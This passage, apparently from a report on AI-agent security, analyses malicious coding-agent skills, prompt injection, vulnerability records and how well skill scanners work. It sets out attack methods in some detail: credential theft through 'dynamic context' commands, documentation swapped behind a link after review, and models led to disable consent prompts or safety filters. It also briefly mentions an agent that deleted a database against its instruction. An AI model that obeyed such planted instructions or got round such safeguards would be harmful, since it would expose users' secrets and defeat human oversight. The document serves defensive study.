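The attacks described so far depend on how the model responds to hostile text, so a good enough model could refuse them. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't depend on the model at all.

The researchers started with Clawsights, a skill they had found in circulation. It offers Claude Code users a place on a leaderboard, and its instructions tell the agent to fetch the user's GitHub token and upload it along with a usage report. When the researchers redirected the upload to their own address and ran the skill in Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the model identified the theft and refused.

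Then they moved the theft. Claude Code lets a skill's author mark certain shell commands as "dynamic context". This is useful for a skill that summarises code changes, because the changes are already in the text when the model receives it. The agent program handles such a skill as follows:

1. It runs the marked commands.
2. It replaces each command in the skill's text with that command's output.
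3. It sends the finished text to the model.

The first step of the altered skill sent the token off the machine. The model then said it would not execute the skill, but this refusal came too late to protect the token. A user who read that reply would think the attack had failed.

Newer models don't reliably detect even the plain version of the attack. When Datadog Security Labs repeated the original test with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the skill every time without identifying the theft. The researchers caution that this result describes only their own runs and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, but it does mean that users can't assume a product that refused once will keep refusing.

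Administrators can turn dynamic context off for most skills with a setting, which the agent program enforces.

Developers can face this risk without installing anything. Claude Code also loads skills from a folder inside the project, so a copy of someone else's code can include a skill that becomes active once the developer trusts the workspace. Subfolders can have their own skills, which load when the agent works there. A developer who checks only the top level of a large project may miss them.

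For a time, code could run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer copied a project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file defined a hook containing an attacker's command. Claude Code read the file during startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

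Anthropic fixed these faults by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before it processes a project's settings. The developer now has a real choice, but may make it without having read any of the files in the folder.

### A skill that passed review

In June 2026, AIR, which sells security products for agents, published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill was presented as a way to design a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and the public record on GitHub.

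The skill contained no malicious code. It told the agent to consult the tool's online documentation, to trust that page over its own knowledge, and to install anything missing without bothering the user. These are reasonable instructions for software that changes quickly. The link led to a site that AIR controlled, at an address that looked like the tool's own. After the skill passed review, AIR replaced the content behind the link.

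AIR submitted the skill to a popular marketplace on GitHub and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The marketplace had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like and newcomers often take as a sign of quality. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. By AIR's count, the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The replacement instructions only collected users' email addresses, but the same route could have delivered much more harmful ones.

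The scanners were unlikely to find the attack in the file. A reviewer could have caught it by checking who owned the linked address, but would have needed to know or look up where Google keeps the documentation. Even that check would fail if an attacker later took over a genuine address.

Some skills accidentally let outsiders send instructions to agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR found 925 live skills that drew instructions or other components from dead links. AIR registered those addresses and, as Sequoia, an investor in the company, puts it, "took control" of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. Owning an address lets AIR send instructions to any agent that follows the link, but the 134,000 figure does not show how many agents would follow a link or obey the instructions.

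SiliconANGLE reports a broader count by the company, which found that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, take instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of those sources are probably harmless now, but their owners can change them later without touching the add-on.

### Pinning, signing and review

Software teams already have three common protections against a bad supplier. Pinning accepts only one exact version of a file, usually by comparing its hash, a short value that is computed from the file's content and changes if the content does. A digital signature lets a program check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. In a review, a person or a scanner reads the material before anyone uses it.

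No single method would have stopped all four of these attacks:

| Attack | Pinning | Signing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a hidden reverse shell | Keeps the malicious version in place | No help if the attacker signs it | Works if somebody reads the script |
| Tool description changed after approval | Works if the agent program checks the description each time | No help, because the server's owner can sign the new text too | Covers only the old text |
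| Documentation page replaced after review | No help, because the skill itself never changed | No help | Works only if the reviewer questions the address |
| Backup to a central server | No help | Identifies the author, not the server's owner | Works only if the reviewer knows which servers the company trusts |

Pinning, signing and review can catch some prompt injection as well as malicious code from a supplier, though Anthropic's view is that they miss prompt injection. A reviewer who read Clawsights would see the theft in plain text, and pinning works as well on a tool's description as on a program. These methods fail on text that enters the context window later, from a source that nobody pinned, signed or reviewed. For example, an audited GitHub connector can still load a hostile file from a stranger's project.

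Pinning a tool's description also doesn't pin its behaviour. Users can pin the code version of a tool that runs on their own machine, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does while the description stays the same. Anthropic therefore recommends treating remote tools from outside its own directory as untrusted and testing them on fake data first.

Signatures are most useful against impersonation. The actor behind 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills imitated well-known brands and could not have produced those brands' signatures. But signatures help only if the agent program requires them and checks them against the right company. They also do not protect users if the attacker steals the publishing credentials, as happened to Cline. Users who had pinned the previous version of Cline's program would have been safe from the unauthorised release.

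A skill's author can make all three methods more effective by copying the linked documentation into the skill. Reviewers then see the text that the agent will read, and a hash or signature covers it. But the copy will go out of date, and somebody will have to review each new version, so many authors will prefer the link for a tool that changes every week.

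## From faults in code to unsafe patterns of behaviour

Software teams pinned, signed and reviewed code long before agents existed. Snyk nonetheless argues, in its post on leaky skills, that agents bring "a fundamental shift in AppSec" (application security, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in software). Security teams used to look for bugs such as SQL injection and buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some input). Under the heading "It's not a bug, it's a behavior", Snyk says they now also have to look for "unsafe cognitive patterns".

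"Cognitive" is an odd word for Snyk's own examples. The fault in moltyverse-email is a sentence in a text file, present before any model reads it. The word would suit Lemkin's deleted database better, because his instruction was sound and the agent violated it. The claim therefore covers both badly written instructions and good instructions that a model fails to follow, and the two need different fixes.

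### Why a model has no parameterised query

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's staff can search orders by surname. A carelessly written program joins whatever they type to the text of a command and sends the database a single string. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command, perhaps so that it returns every order.

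Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query:

1. The program sends the command with an empty slot where the surname will go.
2. The database works out the command's structure, including which table to search and which condition to apply.
3. The program supplies the surname separately.
4. The database compares the surname with its records. If someone has typed a command, the database looks for a customer of that name and finds none.

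The database has settled what the command does before it considers the surname, so nothing in the surname can alter it. A programmer can search the code for queries built the careless way and repair each one for good. (The slots hold only values. If users can choose which table to search, the program has to check their choice against a list.)

A language model has no equivalent of the second step. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. In his view, defences that try to separate the two impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

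He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy that Hardy described. Tymshare could repair its compiler, but an organisation that uses a language model has to reduce the risk and plan for the risk that remains. He suggests that if the organisation can't tolerate that remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

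Steve Wilson of OWASP told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years ago prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now regards prompt injection as unavoidable.

The NCSC article is more cautious about the future. It says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, which leaves open the possibility that a different kind of model could solve the problem. The article recounts that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attack peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

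### Weakness lists and vulnerability records

Security teams use two public catalogues to describe faults. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, lists kinds of weakness. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives a number to each known flaw in a particular product.

In November 2024, MITRE added an entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, which covers software that builds prompts from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directions. MITRE classes this as a form of command injection, which is close to the comparison that David C warns against. It also rates cleaning user input as highly effective. This is true in the entry's first example, where the only valid inputs are two catalogue numbers and a line of code can reject everything else. It doesn't help the letting agency, because tenants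 may describe a broken boiler in any words.

The entry leaves out much of what earlier sections describe. MITRE says a different entry may fit if the main problem is a secret inserted by mistake, or a prompt taken from a third party the developer should not have trusted. Moltyverse-email falls outside the entry because it involves no outsider's text. Older entries, such as the one for writing sensitive information into log files, describe Moltyverse-email's effects but do not mention that an instruction caused them.

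Few CVE records cite CWE-1427. Its page in the database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 in early December 2026. By comparison, VulnCheck, only one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, had more than 10,000 records of all kinds in the preceding 180 days.

At least one of the 32 records doesn't belong there. IBM's record describes an operating system flaw that lets a logged-in user run code with administrator rights, and it doesn't mention a language model. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* includes a similar flaw in building-control software from Johnson Controls. In both cases, a program can load an attacker's file instead of the right one. That type of flaw is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra digit.

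Several of the genuine records describe mistakes that web developers would recognise. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a similar database page, includes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for agents. One of these tools asks a person for consent before it runs Python code, but a crafted prompt could lead the model to turn off the consent request by passing a setting through a second tool. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. In MoviePilot, a program for managing films, the model could get a command past the safety filter by marking it as confirmed. Both programs relied on the model's own input to decide whether a safeguard was needed, much as a badly built online shop would let the model choose the customer number.

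### A coding fault beside an unsafe instruction

Compare a script that prints a login token with a sentence that tells an agent to keep other customers' orders private.

| | Fault in code | Unsafe instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In a line of the program | In a sentence, but its effect also depends on the model, the other text in the context window and the agent's permissions |
| Whether it reproduces | Usually every time, given the same input | In some share of runs, which can change with the model |
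| What a patch is | A new version of the program | A new sentence, a different model or narrower permissions |
| Who is responsible | Mainly the program's maker | Possibly the instruction's writer, the agent program's maker, the model's provider or whoever granted the permissions |
| How severity is judged | By what an attacker could do | The same way, with no standard measure of how often the model complies |

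A flaw that Amazon disclosed in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to locate a fault. Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding service, mishandled mixed text and markup, so an attacker's content could run commands in a customer's workspace if the agent repeated it. According to the record on CIRCL's page, this arose in combination with specific models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A reviewer who read only Kiro's code could not have known which customers were exposed. But the code did contain a fault, which Amazon fixed on its own servers without any action by customers.

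Faults in code and unsafe agent behaviour differ only by degree in how reliably they can be reproduced. Programmers can spend weeks trying to trigger a fault that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order, while some unsafe instructions, like the pasted prompt in Anthropic's exercise, work almost every time. Unsafe behaviour that appears only occasionally is hard to test for. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, 20 tests in a row will all pass about 82% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. MITRE therefore recommends running the same test several times, and again whenever the model or its weights change.

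MITRE's own catalogue shows how uncertain the idea of a patch becomes. As the entry stood in January 2026, one example was a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its system prompt. The corrected version, labelled "good code", kept the token there and added sentences telling the model not to repeat it. MITRE described the risk as "significantly mitigated", then added that the developer could go further by removing secrets from the instructions altogether. For a token, removal is the real patch, and the extra sentences are only a reminder. (MITRE revised the entry's examples in October 2026.)

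A simple edit can also fix an unsafe instruction completely. Deleting the sentence in moltyverse-email that tells the agent to share the key removes that instruction from new copies of the skill. Rewording is a partial fix only when the instruction has to withstand an attacker.

Responsibility is harder to settle because each party can blame another. MITRE says the weakness can be introduced during design, programming, training, configuration, integration and bundling, and different companies may handle each of these stages. Amazon accepted the Kiro flaw as its own even though other companies made the models. Anthropic, by contrast, responded to Guan's report partly by stating that its tool was not hardened against prompt injection, which leaves some of the work of preventing such attacks to users.

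Severity scores were already imprecise before agents. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and the Strands flaw scores 9.2 ("critical") under version 4.0 but 8.1 ("high") under version 3.1. Neither version has a field for the share of attempts in which a model follows the attacker's instructions. A workable substitute, from the NCSC's article, is to assume that the attack succeeds and ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

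### Four reports that Microsoft closed

In early 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four reports he had made about Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Direct and indirect injection could each expose Copilot's system prompt, encoding a file could bypass upload limits, and Copilot would run commands in its sandbox. The security blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's response that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

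Microsoft argued that nothing had crossed a security boundary. A user who extracts the system prompt learns about Copilot but doesn't get anyone else's data, and commands that stay inside a sandbox are running where they should. Russell considered the behaviours risky and the controls broken. An upload limit has failed if a simple change of encoding gets around it, regardless of the consequences. TecnetOne, an IT services company, describes the disagreement as being about whether such faults are threats or known limitations of language models.

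Microsoft accepts that prompt injection can be a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) lists the theft of users' data among its most widely demonstrated effects. The company assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, an injection attack on Copilot that it has since fixed. In a later account of such incidents, Microsoft writes that the tools had not "failed" in a conventional sense but had revealed unexpected ways to misuse them. This view is close to Snyk's "not a bug", although Microsoft handled EchoLeak as it would a bug.

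Other organisations classify such behaviour differently. In November 2026, VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because a logged-in user could get its chat assistant to reveal the system prompt. The flaw received a score of 5.3, or "medium". A report of the same behaviour in another product was closed.

Microsoft's test seems right for the system prompt, which OWASP advises developers to treat as discoverable. It is less convincing for the upload limit, because bypassing the limit matters unless it protects nothing, in which case Microsoft could remove it. A company that counts only completed harm also learns little from the controls that fail before the harm occurs.

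### What OWASP counted

OWASP has responded by describing risks in terms of what agents do. In December 2025 it published its first Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 experts, according to Tenable (2025), which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities. The list includes "cascading failures", in which one agent's error spreads through others; "human-agent trust exploitation", in which an agent's polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful; and "rogue agents", which act against their original purpose. A programmer could not find any of these by searching a codebase, which supports Snyk's claim that the vocabulary of security has shifted.

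OWASP keeps a separate, older Top 10 for applications built on language models, and both lists are needed to cover the shop's refund agent. According to Invicti, the older list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

OWASP published the 2026 edition of the older list on 3 August, and for the first time it checked the experts' votes against recorded incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then used classifiers to sort them. Only 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify, so the ranking draws on those records. Accounts of the evidence use both numbers.

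The votes carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders wanted a large disagreement to be able to move an entry, but did not want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners.

Prompt injection produced one of the largest gaps between the expert vote and the incident data. The experts ranked it first, and it stayed first in the final list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have reached the top ten on incidents alone. A weighted average of ranks could hardly have kept it at the top. If it came first in the vote and eleventh in the data, its average would be 3.5, while sensitive information disclosure would average 2 if it came second in both. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a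 low score in the data.

OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection. Wilson thinks attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, so if defences do explain the low count, protections outside the model must account for much of it.

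Under-reporting is another explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. Three companies paid Guan for his attacks on their coding agents, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so people running older versions had no notice of the risk. A count of public vulnerability records would omit all three cases, as well as thefts that nobody noticed.

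Classification may hide other prompt injections. The theft of Cline's publishing credentials, for example, could reasonably fall under prompt injection, supply chain or disclosure of sensitive information. If each record went into only one category, injections that led to something worse may be in the data under a different category.

Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or programs act on, shows the opposite gap. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Mend.io, which sells application security tools, concludes that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, but the data as described show how often incidents occurred, not what they cost. The data do suggest that security teams, who are used to looking for attackers, may overlook an agent that acts on a wrong answer.

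### The case that little has changed

Mend.io welcomes OWASP's new emphasis but also makes the sceptical case well: "most of this is not new work". Security teams have spent twenty years granting programs only the permissions they need, issuing passwords that soon expire, limiting spending and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible. Hardy's confused deputy is even older. Snyk unintentionally supports the same point when it contrasts a key in a Python script with a key in a prompt, since a rule against leaving keys where many people can read them covers both.

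Many of the most serious cases also depended on an ordinary weakness. In *The Summer of Johann*, a survey of attacks disclosed in August 2025, Willison describes an attack in which an injection led GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn on automatic approval of commands. Denying the agent write access to that file would have blocked the step, however persuasive the injected text was. SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for businesses, chained three vulnerabilities, each of limited concern alone, and CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain* identifies only one as a new type specific to language models. SearchLeak's finder told Windows Central that AI can create new paths into systems that "build on older weaknesses". Prose alone caused few of the credential leaks that Chen and colleagues confirmed.

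The sceptics are right about most of the remedies but less persuasive about the diagnosis, because the old methods depend on a reviewer being able to examine what will run. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that conventional software is fixed, so people can scan and approve it, whereas an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time. He concludes that companies should build fewer gates and get better at detecting failures and adapting to them. This follows only in part, because even fast feedback comes after the first address has leaked. Nobody can approve every action in advance, but limiting a query to one customer's orders also restricts actions that nobody foresaw.

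Even a team that already follows the old principles has some new work to do. It has to review what prose could make an agent do. Searching for stray keys isn't enough, because a sentence can tell an agent to reveal a key without containing one. The team also has to decide how often a rule may fail, which it never has to do for a parameterised query. And it has to expect that an instruction's effect may change even when nobody has edited it. Claude Code refused to run the Clawsights skill with one model and ran it with the next, although the skill's text was the same. Upgrading an ordinary software library can also cause surprises, but a team can often read what changed and keep the old version. With a hosted model, the team can't read what changed, and the provider decides how long the old version stays available.

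## Finding unsafe instructions before and after release

A security review of code often consists mainly of tracing values from where they enter the program to where they leave it. A reviewer can trace values through a prompt or a skill in the same way. They first list the secrets the agent can reach, the tools it can call, the outside text it reads and the channels through which data can leave. Then they mark the sentences in the instructions that connect one item to another.

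### Reviewing a skill line by line

Take an invented skill that files suppliers' invoices:

| Line | Instruction | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the accounting service's token from the settings file | A secret to the context window |
| 2 | Open each new email in the invoice mailbox and follow any filing notes in it | Outside text to the agent's choice of action |
| 3 | Upload the attachment with a command that has the token in the web address | The secret to a command and to server logs |
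| 4 | If an upload fails, post the full error message in the finance channel | Tool output to everyone in the channel |
| 5 | Work through the whole mailbox without asking for confirmation | Nothing, but it removes a check on the other lines |

Error messages often repeat the web address that failed, so lines 1, 3 and 4 together can show the token to the whole finance team. This can happen without an attacker if the accounting service is down for a minute. Line 2 lets anyone who can email an invoice tell the agent what to do, and line 5 means that nobody sees the action before it happens. The reviewer also has to check what the agent's account can access, as well as the text. If the account can read the rest of the disk, many more secrets are at risk than the one token mentioned in the skill.

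A script could break the path from line 1 to line 4 by fetching the token itself, sending it in a header and returning only a status code. Line 2 could instruct the agent to extract the supplier, amount and due date rather than follow notes, although the model would still read the whole email.

Unsafe instructions can be easy to skim past. To find them, Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, split each skill into sentences, bullets, table cells and lines of code, and asked whether deleting each piece would change how much control a person has over the agent. A reviewer also has to read the headings, because they can change what an instruction means. In the paper's example, "push without confirmation" loosens control under the heading "Workflow" but tightens it under "Never".

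By one estimate, about one in 17 of 1.53 million English-language skills contains a line that loosens control over the agent, and 70.1% of such lines apply unconditionally. Most are meant to let a job run without interruption, but an agent given such a line also won't ask before it acts on a misread task or follows instructions from a hostile web page.

Sanko and Tian then tested two open-source scanners on these lines. The scanners caught at most 46% of them, and more than 60% of their alarms were false. When the language model behind the scanners received Sanko and Tian's definitions instead, it caught 61% of the lines, and about 30% of its alarms were false. The scanners had prompted it to look for attacks, which don't include lines that tell an agent to skip a confirmation.

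### From 17,022 skills to 520

Chen and colleagues combined automatic filters, test runs and human judgement in their study of leaked credentials:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Random sample from SkillsMP | 17,022 |
| Keyword matching | 8,679 |
| Three-sentence windows and syntax-tree analysis | 3,156 |
| Sandbox runs with mock keys | 1,427 |
| Manual judgement | 520 |

The keyword search looked for the typical formats of keys and for words such as "token". A harmless sentence like "you will need an API key" also matches, so the researchers examined a window of three sentences of prose around each match. They kept the skill if those sentences also mentioned sending or storing something, or contained manipulative wording. A two-sentence window would have missed instructions that name a key and send it a little later, while a longer one would have paired unrelated words. Line 4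 of the invoice skill doesn't mention the token, but line 3 does, so the three-sentence window would probably catch the pair.

To analyze code, the researchers used syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and show what goes into each function call. They kept a skill if its code passed a possible secret to a call that sends data over the network, prints it or writes it to a file. The analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it could not follow a secret that the code first copied into another variable.

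The researchers then ran the 3,156 candidates in Claude Code, each in its own sandbox for up to 120 seconds. They supplied fake keys through environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own inputs. Each skill's keys carried a unique marker, so the researchers could trace a leaked key to the skill that leaked it. They monitored network traffic, files written to undeclared places, and the output of the agent and its scripts. In normal runs, the agent received an ordinary request. In attacked runs, something the skill read, such as a web page, also contained hostile text.

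Three researchers compared the behavior of each of the 1,427 flagged skills with its documentation. They cleared 907 (64%) because the skill had declared the transfer and needed it. A sandbox can record that a key left the machine, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. It is unknown how many leaks the filters missed, because the researchers never ran the 13,866 skills that the filters rejected.

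### Two leaks in three runs, or one

An agent may behave differently each time, so Chen and colleagues ran each skill three times under each condition. They flagged a skill if a leak appeared in at least two of the three normal runs or at least one of the three attacked runs. They required two leaks in the normal runs to filter out flukes, but reasoned that one successful attack is enough to prove a weakness.

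Suppose a skill leaks with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. In three runs, the chance of exactly two leaks is 3p²(1 − p) and the chance of three is p³, so the chance of at least two is 3p² − 2p³. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Chance of a leak per run | At least two of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 14.3% |
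| 20% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 99.2% |

A skill that leaks in a fifth of its normal runs would therefore escape the normal-run rule about nine times in ten. A key with a unique marker doesn't appear in the wrong place by coincidence, so a single appearance is a real leak, however rarely it recurs. Requiring a repeat would make sense if the measurement itself were unreliable.

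The uneven rules can also cause ordinary leaks to be counted as the result of attacks. If a skill leaks in 20% of runs whether or not it encounters hostile text, the procedure would flag it 54% of the time. In about four-fifths of those cases, only the attacked runs would meet their threshold, so Chen and colleagues would classify the leak as attack-induced. Some of the 237 skills in that category may be ones that leak regardless of attack, in which case their figures understate how often skills leak in ordinary use.

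Developers who test their own agents should count every leak and do more than three runs. A skill that leaks 63% of the time still has about a one in 20 chance of not leaking in three runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, a tester needs 14 runs if the skill leaks 20% of the time and about 300 if it leaks 1% of the time. When leaks are that rare, it is usually easier to remove the agent's access to the secret than to keep testing.

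### What each kind of test can miss

| Test | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | Known phrases, key formats and risky commands | Harmful instructions in ordinary words |
| Model-based scanner | The meaning of the text, and whether the scripts fit the description | Facts outside the package, such as who owns a server; threats that it notices but rates as minor |
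| Execution test | What the agent does in a sandbox | Behaviour that needs a particular trigger, a later session or a real account |

Pattern scanners are weak at detecting attacks written in prose. *MalSkillBench* tested Cisco's Skill Scanner and found that, using patterns alone, it caught 72.0% of attacks split between text and script but only 18.7% of text-only attacks. With a language model added, it caught 83.1% of the text-only attacks.

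Model-based scanners can also recognise an attack and still let it through. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) read the scanners' findings and identified cases where the model had flagged a malicious instruction but rated it too mild to block, or where a later review step had dismissed it. Scanners that run pattern filters first to save money can miss attacks before a model checks for them. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) compares five scanners and traces some missed threats to filters that had already labelled a skill safe.

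An execution test may find nothing because the skill stopped at a missing login. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) tries to prevent this by preparing suitable files and fake credentials for each test, and by imitating applications, such as Gmail, that the sandbox lacks. Attacks that change only what the agent writes are harder to detect with execution tests because they leave no suspicious file or network activity, so *MalSkillBench* had to use a second language model to judge them.

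### How accurate the scanners are

Several groups that don't sell scanners tested them in 2026. *MalSkillBench* used 3,944 malicious skills, most generated for the benchmark, and 4,000 popular harmless ones. Yang and colleagues compared six scanners on seven datasets. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used skills from sources that were not in its own classifiers' training data.

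| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | skill-vetter, with a model | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco's Skill Scanner, with a model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Sentry's Skill Scanner, with a model | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 2% |
| *MalSkillBench* | VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% |
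| Wang and colleagues | Cisco's Skill Scanner, without a model | 97.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | A classifier trained on skill texts | 4.4% | 62.4% |

Most of these scanners either miss a lot or raise many false alarms. Some of the figures depend partly on how the tests were set up. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate is low partly because the harmless skills in *MalSkillBench* had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal. Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main text, so scanning the scripts too might catch more. Their trained classifier flagged just 9.4% of harmless skills when the test skills came from the same sources as its training data, but it seems to have partly learned what those sources looked like.

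Researchers do not always agree on which skills are malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed about only 95 and judged 34 harmless. They left the 28 doubtful cases out of their test, which makes it easier than screening skills in practice.

A scanner with a modest error rate still produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 16 of every 10,000 skills were malicious. At that rate, a scanner as good as skill-vetter would catch about 15 of the 16 and flag about 629 harmless skills, so only one alarm in 43 would be correct. The true share of malicious skills is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher before most alarms were correct.

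Many false alarms come from skills that read their own API key and call their own service, which scanners mistake for key theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for researchers, lists this as a systematic false alarm in its scans and recommends checking each finding against the skill. Other false alarms come from harmless uses of words like "ignore".

Checking the project around a skill removes many more flags. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare flagged skills with the rest of their software projects, and only 15 of 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This result is better evidence of false alarms than of safety, because the model read only short extracts, human reviewers checked just 18 projects, and an attacker can write a convincing project. The check also counted popularity in a skill's favor, but a skill can appear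 popular because of its marketplace, as AIR's skill with the replaceable link did.

### When scanners disagree

Holzbauer and colleagues also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that only one scanner raised the alarm for 81.9% of flagged skills. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the three scanners they compared. They attribute the disagreement largely to differences in what the tools inspect. For example, VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks what the instructions allow an agent to do.

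*Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for sending voice messages that passes an access token to a script as part of a command, much as the release skill did with the chat key. Snyk's scanner rated this as a serious credential risk and blocked the skill. SkillSpector flagged only missing warnings to the user and passed it. Two other scanners passed it without reporting the token, so a majority vote would have approved the skill.

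A clean result from every scanner doesn't prove that a skill is safe either. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two security specialists judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The three scanners found between 22% and 61% of the skills that the specialists thought needed a closer look, and between 51% and 75% of their alarms were justified. The specialists also wanted a closer look at about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A skill could need a closer look without being malicious, and the percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify, not to the whole marketplace.

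Combining tools is still worthwhile if a team knows which problems each one detects well. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested scanners on pairs of skills, one harmless and one with a harmful addition. Cisco's scanner stopped every addition that sent data out but let through every one that switched off a safeguard. SkillSpector missed only one of the additions that switched off a safeguard, but it also held back 47% to 88% of the harmless versions in each of four categories of harm. A team could automatically block skills when a tool reports a kind of problem it identifies reliably, and send its other findings to a person.

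### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, text and tools that was tested. Hoppe makes a similar point about AIR's experiment, in which the agent used the skill some time after the review.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model | Repeat all the tests, including those that passed |
| The system prompt or a skill | Trace the connections again, then test the rules that the new text could affect |
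| A tool's description, code or permissions | Update the lists of secrets and outgoing channels, and test the other tools too, since their descriptions share a context window |
| Text behind a link | Review the new version before the agent reads it |

Scanners that use a language model also need retesting. On real malicious skills from marketplaces, Yang and colleagues found that Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 score of 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another. F1 combines misses and false alarms into a single score from 0 to 1. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports scores above 0.98 for the same scanner with the strongest models, but on a benchmark that Tencent helped create.

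A provider may update a hosted model without notice, so teams should also repeat their tests on a schedule. The agent program can detect unannounced changes to linked text by comparing the page's hash with that of the reviewed version. It must hash the copy the agent is about to read, because a hostile server can send a clean page to the checker and a different one to the agent.

Small changes in a failure rate are hard to detect. If an agent leaks in 1% of runs with the old model and 2% with the new one, 300 runs of each would produce about three and six leaks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is more practical to set a maximum failure rate in advance and test each version against it.

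### Logs that don't become another leak

No set of tests covers everything that users and strangers will write, so a team also needs records of what the agent does after release. Enough detail to reconstruct an incident would include, for each tool call:

- the time, the session and the user the agent was working for
- the model's version, and hashes of the system prompt, skills and tool descriptions in use
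- the sources of any outside text already in the context window
- the tool, its inputs with secrets removed, and the destination, including the account there
- the rule or person that allowed the call, and what happened

Recording the account matters because the theft through Claude Cowork would have looked like normal traffic in a log of addresses alone. Recording the sources of outside text lets an investigator connect a strange email with a web page that the agent read just before sending it.

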